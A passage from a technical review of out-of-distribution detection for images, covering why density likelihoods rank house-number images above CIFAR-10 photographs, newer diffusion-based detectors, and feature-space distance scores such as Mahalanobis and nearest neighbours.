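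Further assumptions change the answer. The table lists what Garov and Chaudhuri proved for distributions that do not overlap.

| Further assumption | Sample size may vary with the distribution | One sample size for all distributions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| A known minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar data | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar data have a known maximum width |
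| A known limit on how abruptly the familiar or the unfamiliar density changes | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar data have a known maximum width |
| Familiar data fill a convex region (two or more dimensions) | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| The same, and the familiar data have a density | Learnable | Not learnable |

Photographs fit most of these assumptions badly. The set of photographs is curved, so it is not convex. If photographs lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, they have no density in pixel space. The minimum gap is the most plausible condition for house numbers and CIFAR-10, and the algorithm for it accepts any image that lies within the gap's width of a training image. But every familiar image must then lie within that distance of a training image. The number of training images needed grows exponentially with the data's intrinsic dimension, so even when a guarantee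 exists, it can require far more photographs than anyone has.

### The critique of current detectors

Li and colleagues extend the argument against density to almost every common kind of detector. They argue that a detector should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, and that existing methods estimate other quantities. Some measure how unsure a classifier is about an input's label, and others how far the input lies from the training data in feature space, the space of a trained network's internal outputs.

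In one experiment, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95 percent accuracy. It was then shown dogs. A feature-distance score detected them as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training did not require the network to learn what separates dogs from cats.

Li and colleagues tested how well a network's features can separate familiar from unfamiliar images by training a linear classifier on the features of both. Real detectors can't train on the unfamiliar images they have to detect. When the classifier had to separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from classes outside the standard thousand, its error was more than 5 percent even with the largest network's features. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is too strong, since a non-linear classifier might do better with the same features.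 The larger practical problem was choosing which features to compare. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but finding them required the unfamiliar images. Directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on wildlife photographs.

Classifier confidence also did poorly. The researchers tested 14 networks trained in various ways, with ImageNet as the familiar data and three unfamiliar sets. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, the detectors accepted 66.5 percent of unfamiliar ones on average. Familiar images that show several objects were especially hard to distinguish from unfamiliar ones, because more than one label fits and the classifier's confidence is rightly low. Confidence separated these images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

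The critique also covers the usual remedies:

- Combining features with confidence helped on some datasets and not on others.
- Training the classifier to be unsure about a collection of outliers improved detection on most test sets, though not on MNIST. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered versions of familiar classes.
- Averaging over many plausible models became less useful as the training set grew, because the models came to agree.
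- An extra "other" class worked only for inputs like its examples. With cups and skyscrapers as the examples, a network trained on keyboards and porcupines caught bottles and cans but missed hamsters and mice.

In the most direct test of density, researchers fitted Gaussians to ImageNet features and then deliberately made the fit worse. As the likelihood of in-distribution test images fell, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. This reproduces the one-dimensional result on real data, but it shows only that a better density model can be worse at detecting out-of-distribution images, not that this is usually the case.

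### Shifts that occur in practice

Engineers can reply that a useful detector does not have to recognise every kind of unfamiliar input. The impossibility theorems concern the worst case over a huge collection of distributions, many of which no camera will produce. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. Li and colleagues partly agree. They found that training on large and varied collections generally improves detection, and they regard an "other" class as the most natural remedy when its examples represent the inputs the system will meet.

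The reply is good, but the theoretical point still holds, because a list of expected shifts is a rough description of the second distribution. How much the list helps depends on whether anyone can write it. The maker of a European traffic-sign detector can collect Chinese signs before selling it in China. Li and colleagues describe autonomous driving as the harder case, because unfamiliar inputs are certain to appear on the road but differ each time.

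## Whether better generative models remove the failure

Better models should gradually correct the high likelihoods assigned to house numbers if these are modelling errors, but the reversal should persist if even correctly estimated densities are misleading. Image models have improved greatly since 2018, so researchers can now check which prediction holds.

If the reversal disappeared with better models, that would be strong evidence that poor fit had caused it. Its persistence is weaker evidence against poor fit, because misplacing a tiny amount of probability is enough to cause the reversal, and a newer model can still do that even with better samples and better held-out likelihoods.

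### Raw likelihood in newer models

*The Signal in the Noise* uses flow matching, a recent way of training a continuous normalizing flow. Training mixes each photograph with random noise in varying proportions, and a network learns the direction from the noise to the photograph. Following these directions backwards turns an image into noise and gives its likelihood. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.105 on SVHN, hardly better than the 0.075 that Choi and colleagues found with Glow. A flow trained on CelebA scored 0.179 on SVHN. Likelihood still worked when the flow was trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10 was the unfamiliar set, with an AUROC of 0.980.

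The same CIFAR-10 flow also scored altered copies of CIFAR-10 test images. The alterations changed only the image quality, so differences in content cannot explain the results. Likelihood detected added noise perfectly, but its AUROC was 0.19 for altered contrast and 0.20 for blur. An AUROC of 0.20 means that a randomly chosen blurred image had a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen sharp one about 80% of the time.

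Diffusion models give similar results. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *GEPC*, list likelihood AUROCs from earlier benchmarks, including 0.091 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.105 for CelebA against SVHN. They attribute these results to a single model trained on CelebA, which is doubtful. With a fixed score, the AUROCs for two datasets must add up to 1 when the datasets swap roles, but the listed figures for CIFAR-10 and CelebA add up to 1.39. The results probably came from a separate model for each familiar dataset.

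One apparent exception is *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026), which reports an AUROC of 0.545 for a diffusion model's likelihood on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. However, the likelihood reaches only 0.635 with the datasets swapped, where other models exceed 0.95. A noisier calculation of the likelihood would push both figures towards 0.5, so these results are poor evidence that a better model has fixed the ranking.

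### The images with the highest density

Newer density models also rank images within a single dataset much as older ones did. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026) extended Guth and colleagues' method to noise that varies across the image, using a network of about 70 million parameters instead of 13 million. On 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images, the model gave the highest densities to single objects on plain backgrounds and the lowest to dense textures. The flow in *The Signal in the Noise* likewise gave its highest likelihoods to simple images with constant backgrounds.

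When Zilberstein and colleagues plotted the log densities of 50,000 colour ImageNet test images, they found a second, smaller peak at high density, made up of greyscale photographs. A greyscale picture stored in colour format has equal red, green and blue values at each pixel, so all such pictures lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace of the full 12,288-dimensional space.

As a rough calculation, suppose that knowing a colour photograph's red values narrows each of its 8,192 green and blue values to about 16 levels, while a greyscale picture allows only one. The greyscale picture's density is then higher by a factor of 16^8,192, or about 10^9,864. If only one ImageNet photograph in a thousand were greyscale, the greyscale picture's correct density would still be about 10^9,861 times the colour photograph's.

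A perfect model of ImageNet should therefore have this peak. The peak is a real example of the dense but improbable component in Kamkari and colleagues' mixture, although here the component belongs to the familiar data. A model can thus be right to assign very high density to a rare and simple kind of image. This does not justify the density that a CIFAR-10 model assigns to house numbers, because CIFAR-10 contains no comparable group of house numbers.

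Zilberstein and colleagues tested their model by covering part of a picture with a square of noise, then estimating the square's size and noise level by finding the values that gave the highest density. The estimates were accurate, but a model trained without the term that ties different kinds of noise together failed. This supports the model's comparisons between noise conditions, but it does not test whether the model correctly compares the densities of two clean photographs.

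One reason to doubt such comparisons is that gradients alone do not determine the relative densities of separate clusters. *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (Yu, OuYang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, contrary to a common belief, training on gradients at many noise levels does not solve this problem. In a one-dimensional test with two peaks, the error became large when the peaks were far apart. Learning from joint changes in the data and the noise level almost eliminated it.

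Guth et al. and Zilberstein et al. also use changes in noise level, which gives their models some protection. But the remedy works by keeping comparisons in regions with many samples, and CIFAR-10 has none near a clean image of a house number. The models may therefore still fit poorly where the paradox occurs.

### Why denoising error can reverse too

An obvious alternative to likelihood is to add noise to an image, let the diffusion model remove it, and measure the error. A model trained on CIFAR-10 should restore CIFAR-10 photographs best. Javid and colleagues found the opposite for house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.148, and derived an equation that explains how this can happen:

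error on unfamiliar images − error on familiar images = difference in difficulty + mismatch

All the terms are averages at one noise level. The difficulty of a dataset is the error that its own ideal denoiser would make. The mismatch is the squared difference between the two ideal denoisers' outputs on noisy unfamiliar images, so it can't be negative. The equation has the same structure as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's, with difficulty in place of entropy. If unfamiliar images are easy enough to denoise, even a perfect model of the familiar data will have lower error on them than on familiar images.

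To measure the terms, Javid and colleagues trained another denoiser on SVHN. House numbers were much easier to denoise than CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 photographs, and the mismatch cancelled only 18 to 51 percent of that advantage. The sum of the measured terms was within 8.3 percent of the actual gap. However, these measurements used trained denoisers rather than ideal ones. A perfect CIFAR-10 denoiser might turn a noisy house number into something like an animal, which would make the mismatch much larger.

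### Detectors that use other signals

Recent detectors keep the generative model but replace likelihood with some other measurement of how it responds to an image.

*The Signal in the Noise* examines the noise that the flow produces from an image. For a familiar 32 by 32 colour image, the 3,072 entries should look like independent draws from a bell curve. The detector checks this with two tests. The first sorts the entries and compares them with that curve. The second splits the noise into frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their power by the mean, which gives about 1 for independent noise and more if the noise has repeating patterns. The detector ranks both results against those of familiar images and uses the more extreme one.

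On SVHN, this test scored 0.946 with the same CIFAR-10 flow whose likelihood scored 0.105, so the flow contained the information needed to detect house numbers. The test did less well on CelebA, scoring 0.671. The test's mistakes are also evidence of a flaw in the flow, because large plain backgrounds stay visible in the noise even for CIFAR-10 images.

EigenScore, which Shoushtari and colleagues published in 2026, uses the uncertainty in denoising. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one, and their covariance matrix describes how they differ. If y is the noisy image, t the noise variance and x̂(y) the ideal denoiser's output, then

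covariance of the possible clean images = t × ∂x̂/∂y

so one can estimate the matrix by seeing how the output responds to small changes in the input. Its largest eigenvalues measure the variation in the most uncertain directions, and high values suggest an unfamiliar image.

Javid and colleagues illustrate why this can work when denoising error fails. Suppose familiar data lie on two parallel sheets and unfamiliar data lie halfway between them. Under heavy noise, a point's original sheet is unclear, so the best denoiser predicts a position near the middle. This prediction is almost correct for the unfamiliar points but wrong for the familiar ones. However, uncertainty about the sheet is also greatest in the middle, which produces a large eigenvalue in the covariance.

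Rouzoumka and colleagues test symmetry instead. Their detector, GEPC, adds noise to an image and computes the model's gradient of the log density. It then flips, rotates or slightly shifts the noisy image, computes the gradient again and reverses the transformation on the result. If the training distribution is symmetric, the two gradients should agree near familiar images, but training does little to make them agree elsewhere. Photographs are only roughly symmetric (upside-down faces are rare, for example), so the detector compares the disagreement with its usual level on familiar images. It needs 16 evaluations of the network, compared with 1,000 for the likelihood.

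Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*, reduce the model's response to two numbers. They add increasing amounts of noise to an image and record the network's noise prediction ε_t at each step. Then

path energy = Σ ‖ε_t‖²

dynamics energy = Σ ‖ε_(t+1) − ε_t‖²

The detector describes each input with two numbers, one measuring the size of the predictions and the other how abruptly they change. It compares these numbers with those of about 100 familiar images and flags an input that lies too far from them. With only two dimensions, 100 examples can cover the familiar region, but they would be far too few in pixel space.

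Javid and colleagues' detector, DUO, combines denoising error with a measurement inside the network. For the internal measurement, it shifts the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions, records how an intermediate layer responds, and adds up the three largest eigenvalues of the responses. To choose the layer without OOD data, it checks which one best separates familiar images from flipped and rotated copies. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and SVHN as the unfamiliar one, the internal measurement alone had an AUROC of 0.988, and adding the unreliable denoising error barely changed it. When the two sets were swapped, adding the error raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.995.

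The table compares AUROC values for 32-by-32-pixel images, with the familiar dataset listed first in each pair. The EigenScore results come from Javid and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the EigenScore paper.

| Score | Model trained on | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CelebA / SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow likelihood | Familiar data | 0.105 | 0.496 | Not tested | 0.179 |
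| Test of recovered noise | Familiar data | 0.946 | 0.671 | Not tested | 0.986 |
| EigenScore | Familiar data | 0.810 | 0.873 | 0.880 | 0.888 |
| GEPC | CelebA | 0.842 | 0.999 | 0.554 | 1.000 |
| Two energies | CelebA | 0.951 | 0.965 | 0.547 | 1.000 |
| DUO | Familiar data | 0.986 | 0.872 | 0.876 | 1.000 |

None of these detectors uses a separate pre-trained image encoder. The noise test, EigenScore and DUO use models trained only on the familiar images, although DUO uses its model's internal features as well as its outputs. GEPC and the two-energy detector use a diffusion model trained on outside data (celebrity faces), but they use only its pixel-sized outputs.

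Small differences in the table mean little, because the same detector can score very differently in different papers. DDPM-OOD, an older detector based on denoising error, scores 0.944 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN in Javid and colleagues' comparison, 0.390 in Rouzoumka and colleagues' and 0.085 in Li and colleagues'. Li and colleagues also report two scores for their own detector on this pair, 0.951 in their main table and 0.881 in their text. The improvement over raw likelihood is far more consistent than the ranking of the detectors.

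Near-OOD images remain difficult to detect. GEPC and the two-energy detector do little better than guessing on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. EigenScore and DUO reach about 0.88, but their scores drop to 0.642 and 0.657 when CIFAR-100 is the familiar set. This drop is too large to come from the choice of test images, even with only 500 from each set. DUO also scores 0.544 on CIFAR-100 against CelebA, missing a change of subject that any person would notice.

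### Evidence from larger images

Almost all of these results come from 32 by 32 images. Javid and colleagues also tested ImageNet at 64 by 64. Denoising error failed there too on house numbers, with DDPM-OOD reaching an AUROC of only 0.208. DUO scored 0.952 on house numbers and 0.813 on textures.

Their largest images are 256 by 256 photographs of human faces, with 196,608 values each, a quarter of the number in the 512 by 512 case. The unfamiliar images were animal faces and microscope pictures. DUO scored 0.999 on both. GEPC scored 0.818 on the animal faces and 0.834 on the microscope pictures, and EigenScore scored 0.532 and 0.899. EigenScore's average was lower than at 32 by 32, and DUO's was higher. The subjects changed along with the resolution, so these results don't isolate the effect of resolution.

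Rouzoumka and colleagues applied GEPC to 256 by 256 radar patches, using a diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs of scenes. The gradients differed little over open sea and strongly around ships and their wakes, so the method can locate some anomalies in larger images, but a bright ship on uniform water is fairly easy to detect.

Resizing can also make a high-resolution test misleading. *The Signal in the Noise* cites an experiment with DiffPath, a detector that follows an image's path through a diffusion model. DiffPath's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when the researchers enlarged the smaller pictures and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging blurred one dataset, and the detector responded to the blur. The standard house-number images are 32 by 32, so enlarging them could cause the same problem in the 64 by 64 test.

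High-resolution evidence is therefore limited to one face dataset, compared with two clearly different unfamiliar sets, and the radar images. None of it reaches 512 by 512. The face comparison doesn't include raw likelihood, so it can't show whether the paradox gets stronger or weaker as resolution increases. The closest evidence is the earlier search for extreme cases, which found cartoons with very high densities under a 256 by 256 face model but didn't test ordinary unfamiliar photographs.

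### Consequences for the explanations

The reversal persists in better models, which rules out the simplest form of the poor-fit explanation, that the models of 2018 were not good enough. A shared bias could still explain it. The flow-matching model, Zilberstein and colleagues' density model and the denoisers in DUO all use U-Nets, convolutional networks that process an image at several scales. These models are better than Glow but may have the same preference for local patterns. A fairer test would compare equally accurate models with very different architectures.

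The entropy argument fits the results well. Blurring a photograph makes it more predictable and raises its likelihood, and images of house numbers are easier to denoise than images of animals and vehicles. Both effects would be expected if predictability raised likelihood more than unfamiliarity lowered it.

The noise test's success supports the distinction between density and probability, because the flow maps images of house numbers to noise that it would almost never sample. But it could do so whether the high density it assigns to those images is correct or an error.

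The greyscale peak supports the geometric account by confirming that a drop in dimension can greatly raise density in real data. EigenScore seems to conflict with this account, because it treats large uncertainty as a sign that an image is out of distribution, while Kamkari and colleagues' detector treats low dimension as one. The two signs are compatible, since an image can have few uncertain directions and still vary greatly along one of them. In DUO's tests on SVHN, sensitivity at the denoiser's output was about the same or lower for house numbers compared with familiar photographs, which agrees with the geometric account. Sensitivity was higher for house numbers only in intermediate layers.

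GEPC and the two-energy detector are the most relevant to what a detector should measure. A model trained on faces does not estimate the CIFAR-10 density, yet its responses can separate CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers. That task evidently requires only a suitable comparison of low-level image properties. The same responses almost completely fail to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which differ mainly in what the pictures show.

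## Whether learned features escape the problem

It is hard to tell what a picture shows from its pixel values, so most detectors in practical use work in feature space. They usually take as input the few hundred or few thousand numbers, called features, that a trained network computes just before its output. The output layer can separate the classes only if earlier layers have already moved them apart, so training makes the distance between images' features reflect what the images show. In a good feature space, shifting the wallpaper behind a cat should change the features far less than replacing the cat with a dog.

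Feature vectors are also shorter than the images they represent. Many networks accept 224 by 224 pictures, so a 512 by 512 RGB image first shrinks from 786,432 values to 150,528, and the network reduces those to perhaps 768 or 2,048 features. But distances between points with independent coordinates lose most of their contrast by 20 dimensions, so any improvement must come mainly from how the features are arranged.

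### Two distance scores

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to how much familiar features normally vary. Let φ(x) be the feature vector of image x, μ_c the average feature vector of class c, and Σ the covariance matrix of the training features around their class averages. Then

M(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

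A higher score means a more unusual image. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides the squared deviation along each principal direction by the variance in that direction. A deviation of 3 adds 9 to the score where familiar features have a standard deviation of 1, and 900 where they have a standard deviation of 0.1. If every class is Gaussian with the same Σ, ranking images by M(x) is equivalent to ranking them by density under the nearest class, so the score is a version of Bishop's rule applied in feature space.

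The original Mahalanobis detector, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), combined scores from several layers of a classifier. *Igeood* (2022) explains that choosing the weights for combining them required OOD examples. Most later versions use only the layer before the output. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) found that the score works because it uses information that is not useful for classification. This may be because the score divides by the variance, which amplifies directions in which the features of familiar images vary little. An unfamiliar image can stand out in those directions even if the classifier ignores them.

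Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the Gaussian assumption, which their networks' features had failed in a statistical test. They divide each feature vector by its length, z(x) = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖, and use the distance to the k-th nearest training vector:

r_k(x) = ‖z(x) − z_(k)‖

The value of k is 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The table gives the average miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar ones. Contrastive training explicitly pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes other images away.

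| Familiar data | Network training | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 87.4% | 54.7% |
| ImageNet | Contrastive | 63.2% | 38.5% |

Both scores do well on the standard test case. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on SVHN house numbers was 0.978 for Mahalanobis and 0.955 for nearest neighbours. Pixel likelihoods often have an AUROC below 0.1 on the same test.

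### Why the length of the feature vector matters

The nearest-neighbour detector's miss rate on ImageNet was 61 percentage points higher when it did not divide feature vectors by their length. Sun and colleagues found that familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, so two familiar images can be far apart even when their vectors point the same way.

Suppose a familiar image has a feature vector of length 20, and its nearest training image has one of length 12 in the same direction. They are 8 apart. An unfamiliar image with a vector of length 3 is only 7 from a training vector of length 8 that points 60 degrees away, so the detector would rank the unfamiliar image as more normal. After normalisation, the distances are 0 and 1, and the detector would rank the two images correctly.

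The Mahalanobis score has a similar weakness, which Müller and Hein (2025) diagnosed in *Mahalanobis++* using a property of high-dimensional Gaussians. If a class were Gaussian, the squared lengths of its feature vectors would concentrate around the sum of the variances plus ‖μ_c‖². In several networks, the lengths instead varied widely, both within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors got low scores whether they were familiar or not.

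A black or single-colour image often produces weak activity in the network and hence a short vector, so the detector accepts it. Distance scores in pixel space also favour blank images. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with simple synthetic images and counted a test as failed if the miss rate reached 10 percent. The SwinV2 network failed ten, and a network based on the image-and-text model CLIP failed fourteen. Normalising the features before estimating the averages and Σ removed every failure in both networks.

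Across 44 ImageNet networks, normalisation lowered the Mahalanobis score's average miss rate from 42.5 to 34.9 percent. It did not help two networks whose feature lengths were already close to what the Gaussian model predicts. The nearest-neighbour score did worse than the Mahalanobis score on the same networks, missing 48.9 percent, whereas it did better in Sun and colleagues' results. Which distance works better evidently depends on the network that supplies the features.

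### The curse in a milder form

Feature space must be less empty than pixel space, because a nearest-neighbour detector that uses learned features needs only a small fraction of the training images to perform about as well. Sun and colleagues kept a random 1 percent of the ImageNet feature vectors, about ten per class, and reduced k from 1,000 to 10. The miss rate hardly changed, at 54.3 percent compared with 54.7. Ten examples could not cover a region that varied freely in 2,048 dimensions, so the features must form clusters compact enough for a few points to represent.

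High dimension does more harm when a detector has to estimate a covariance matrix. For 2,048 features, the matrix has 2,048 × 2,049 / 2 = 2,098,176 free entries. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) note in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* that image collections typically have 1,000 to 5,000 examples per class. A thousand examples vary in at most 999 directions, so a matrix estimated from them has no inverse. *Igeood* describes the usual substitute, a pseudo-inverse, which gives no weight to directions in which the training features never varied, even though an unfamiliar image might differ in those directions.

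Even when the estimated covariance matrix has an inverse, that inverse can be badly wrong. If we fit a Gaussian to n points in d dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages d for the fitted points but about d × n/(n − d) for new points from the same source. With 2,000 features and 5,000 points, these averages are 2,000 and about 3,333, which correspond to distances of about 45 and 58. In Maciejewski and colleagues' simulation of this case, OOD points were recognisable only beyond a distance of about 62. With 20,000 training points, that threshold fell to about 50.

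A developer can allow for the general increase by setting the threshold on held-out images, but the random errors in Σ remain and can hide small differences. In a simulation with two classes of 1,000 points each and 2,000 features, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell to about 0.5. A method that compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours stayed above 0.8. The simulation put the Mahalanobis score at a disadvantage because the features were independent with equal variances, so a covariance matrix provided no useful information. When the in-distribution features were correlated and the OOD features were not, the Mahalanobis score separated them much better.

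On real networks, neither Euclidean nor Mahalanobis distance was consistently better. On a CIFAR-10 network, Euclidean distance to the nearest class average had an AUROC of 0.930 on SVHN and 0.874 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.911 and 0.782 for Mahalanobis distance with a shared Σ. On a CIFAR-100 network tested with SVHN, Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC, at 0.818 compared with 0.752. A simpler version of Mahalanobis distance, which uses each feature's variance but ignores correlations, did better than both, at 0.859.

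If covariance estimation is the main difficulty, reducing the number of features should help the Mahalanobis score more than the nearest-neighbour score. Lakkapragada, Raff and colleagues tested this in *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements* (2024) using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and 128 components, the Mahalanobis AUROC on near-OOD images rose from 0.587 to 0.737, while the nearest-neighbour AUROC moved from 0.802 to 0.803. On the full ImageNet data, both methods did worse, perhaps because the discarded directions contained information useful for detection.

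Ghosal and colleagues instead changed how the classifier is trained. An ordinary classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum of all the features. Their method, Subspace Nearest Neighbor, keeps only the features that contribute most to each class score for a given image, so the scores for "dog" and "bird" can depend on different features. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's average miss rate from 47.2 to 31.3 percent. On the near-OOD test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the miss rate fell only from 58.3 to 50.1 percent.

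The best results came from keeping about a quarter of the network's 342 features. Keeping only 5 percent made detection worse, as Ghosal and colleagues' theory predicts, because too few features remained to separate the two groups. But the finished detector measures distance using all 342 features of the retrained network, so its advantage may come more from better-organised features than from a smaller space. The choice of features mattered, since the miss rate was 64.0 percent after training on the least relevant features and 42.2 percent after training on random ones.

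### Pre-trained encoders

A classifier's features capture what it had to learn to predict its labels, which is why Li and colleagues' network, trained to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, could barely detect dogs as out-of-distribution. Encoders trained on huge, varied image collections capture much more. For example, CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, and DINOv2 learns without labels by training one network to reproduce another's output.

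*Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) combines features from three encoders, CLIP, DINOv2 and ViT-MSN. Its detector counts neighbours in feature space. For example, it counts the reference images that are at least as close to the new image as to their own k-th nearest neighbour. It turns these counts into four measurements per image and fits a density model to them. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC was 0.995 on SVHN and 0.976 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.065 and 0.520 for a flow's pixel likelihood. On NINCO and SSB-Hard, two difficult near-OOD sets for ImageNet, Forte reached 0.983 and 0.950.

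Two of Forte's four measurements depend on how close an image is to the other test images, and Ganguly and colleagues accept that Forte therefore partly tests a whole batch. An online service that receives one picture from each user could not compute these two measurements in the same way. Some of Forte's lead over detectors that judge each image alone may come from the extra information in the other test images.

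Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, returned to likelihood but computed it on features. Separate diffusion models learn the density of features from CLIP, DINOv2 and ResNet-50, an image classifier. The detector, which needs no OOD examples, ranks each likelihood among those of held-out familiar images and uses the lowest rank, so an unusually low likelihood under one model is enough to flag an image.

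The table compares AUROC values, with the familiar data listed first. "Altered" means CIFAR-10 test images with blur, noise and other corruptions. LMD is a pixel-space diffusion detector that masks parts of an image, fills them in and measures how much the result differs from the original.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / altered | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 |
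|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 0.992 | 0.607 | Not tested | 0.985 | 0.568 |
| CLIP likelihood | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.706 |
| DINOv2 likelihood | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 | 0.642 | 0.923 |
| ResNet-50 likelihood | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 | 0.519 | 0.627 |
| All three encoders | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 | 0.806 | 0.892 |
| DINOv2 nearest neighbours | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 | 0.881 | 0.930 |

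The likelihood reversal on house numbers disappears in all three feature spaces, although the score is still a density. This fits Le Lan and Dinh's argument that the choice of coordinates matters as much as the accuracy of the density. But feature likelihoods are not always reliable. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the ResNet-50 likelihood was little better than guessing at detecting house numbers.

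The combined detector scores lower than LMD on house numbers, 0.951 against 0.992 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, and the gap is wider with CIFAR-100. It scores much higher than LMD on near-OOD images, where LMD can fill in the missing parts of an unfamiliar animal about as well as those of a familiar one. LMD also uses features from a trained network, because it measures the distance between the original and filled-in pictures with LPIPS.

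A plain nearest-neighbour search on DINOv2 features beats the combination in every column except the altered images. So the combination's main advantage is that it handles a wider range of test images. Removing CLIP lowered the combination's AUROC on SVHN to 0.829, removing DINOv2 lowered it on CIFAR-100 to 0.830, and removing ResNet-50 lowered it on the altered images to 0.834.

These comparisons favour the encoders because the pixel models usually train on CIFAR-10 alone, while the encoders have trained on many more images, probably including plenty of animals, vehicles and numbers. Much of the gain on near-OOD images may come from the extra training data. This is a good reason for a developer to use the encoders, but it means the results do not isolate the effect of using learned features instead of pixels.

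### Many images with the same features

DINOv2 works poorly for detecting altered images because its training encourages it to give similar features to a sharp picture of a dog and a blurred one. This helps distances between features reflect image content, but it leaves a detector that uses only those features with little information about the blur.

The same loss occurs on a much larger scale. An encoder with 768 outputs can reflect at most 768 independent small changes to an image. A 224 by 224 RGB image can change in 150,528 independent ways, so at least 149,760 of them leave the features unchanged, to a first approximation. For the original 512 by 512 image, the number is at least 785,664. A detector that uses only the features must give the same score to any two images that share them, however different the images look.

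This count describes small changes and does not tell us how far an image can move without changing its features, or what it would look like when it got there. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, published in March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli studied a related question about classifiers. They wanted to know how large a part of pixel space a network confidently assigns to one class. For images with D values between 0 and 1, they defined a network's perceptual manifold for class c as

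PM_c = { x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. They collected samples by starting from random noise and altering it until the network's confidence passed the threshold. To measure the samples' dimension, they used the two-neighbour method and the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

Here λ_j is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. The table shows the results. For CLIP, the set contains images whose features closely match a text description.

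| Network | Values per image | Confidently assigned images | Natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | About 3,060 | About 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | About 2,650 | About 10 |
| ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | Over 130,000 | About 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | Over 135,000 | About 20 |

The two-neighbour method gave a smaller but still large gap. On CIFAR-10, it estimated at least 500 dimensions for the classifier's images and about 20 for natural ones. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. Most of the sampled images look like noise to a person.

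The CLIP result shows that the effect extends beyond classifiers with fixed labels, but the threshold was unusually high. It required a similarity of 0.6 between image and text, while real photographs reach only about 0.3 with a vague description such as "an image of a cat". The set of images that meet the threshold therefore excludes typical photographs of the thing described. A meaningless string of letters also produced a set of about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", so the dimension seems to depend little on the concept.

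### Distance to a class region

High dimension matters here because it can bring a region close to every image. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in D-dimensional pixel space. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is

E[distance²] ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The random image and the ellipsoid's centre differ by an average squared amount of 1/6 in each coordinate. In the D − d directions perpendicular to the ellipsoid, nothing reduces that difference, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the image lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's radius counts.

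With D = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance from a random image to a 20-dimensional ellipsoid is about 509, hardly less than the average of 512 between two random images. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid, the simulated value was about 50. The formula gives only 11 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and so ignores its short axes, but the formula and the simulation both give smaller distances for higher-dimensional ellipsoids.

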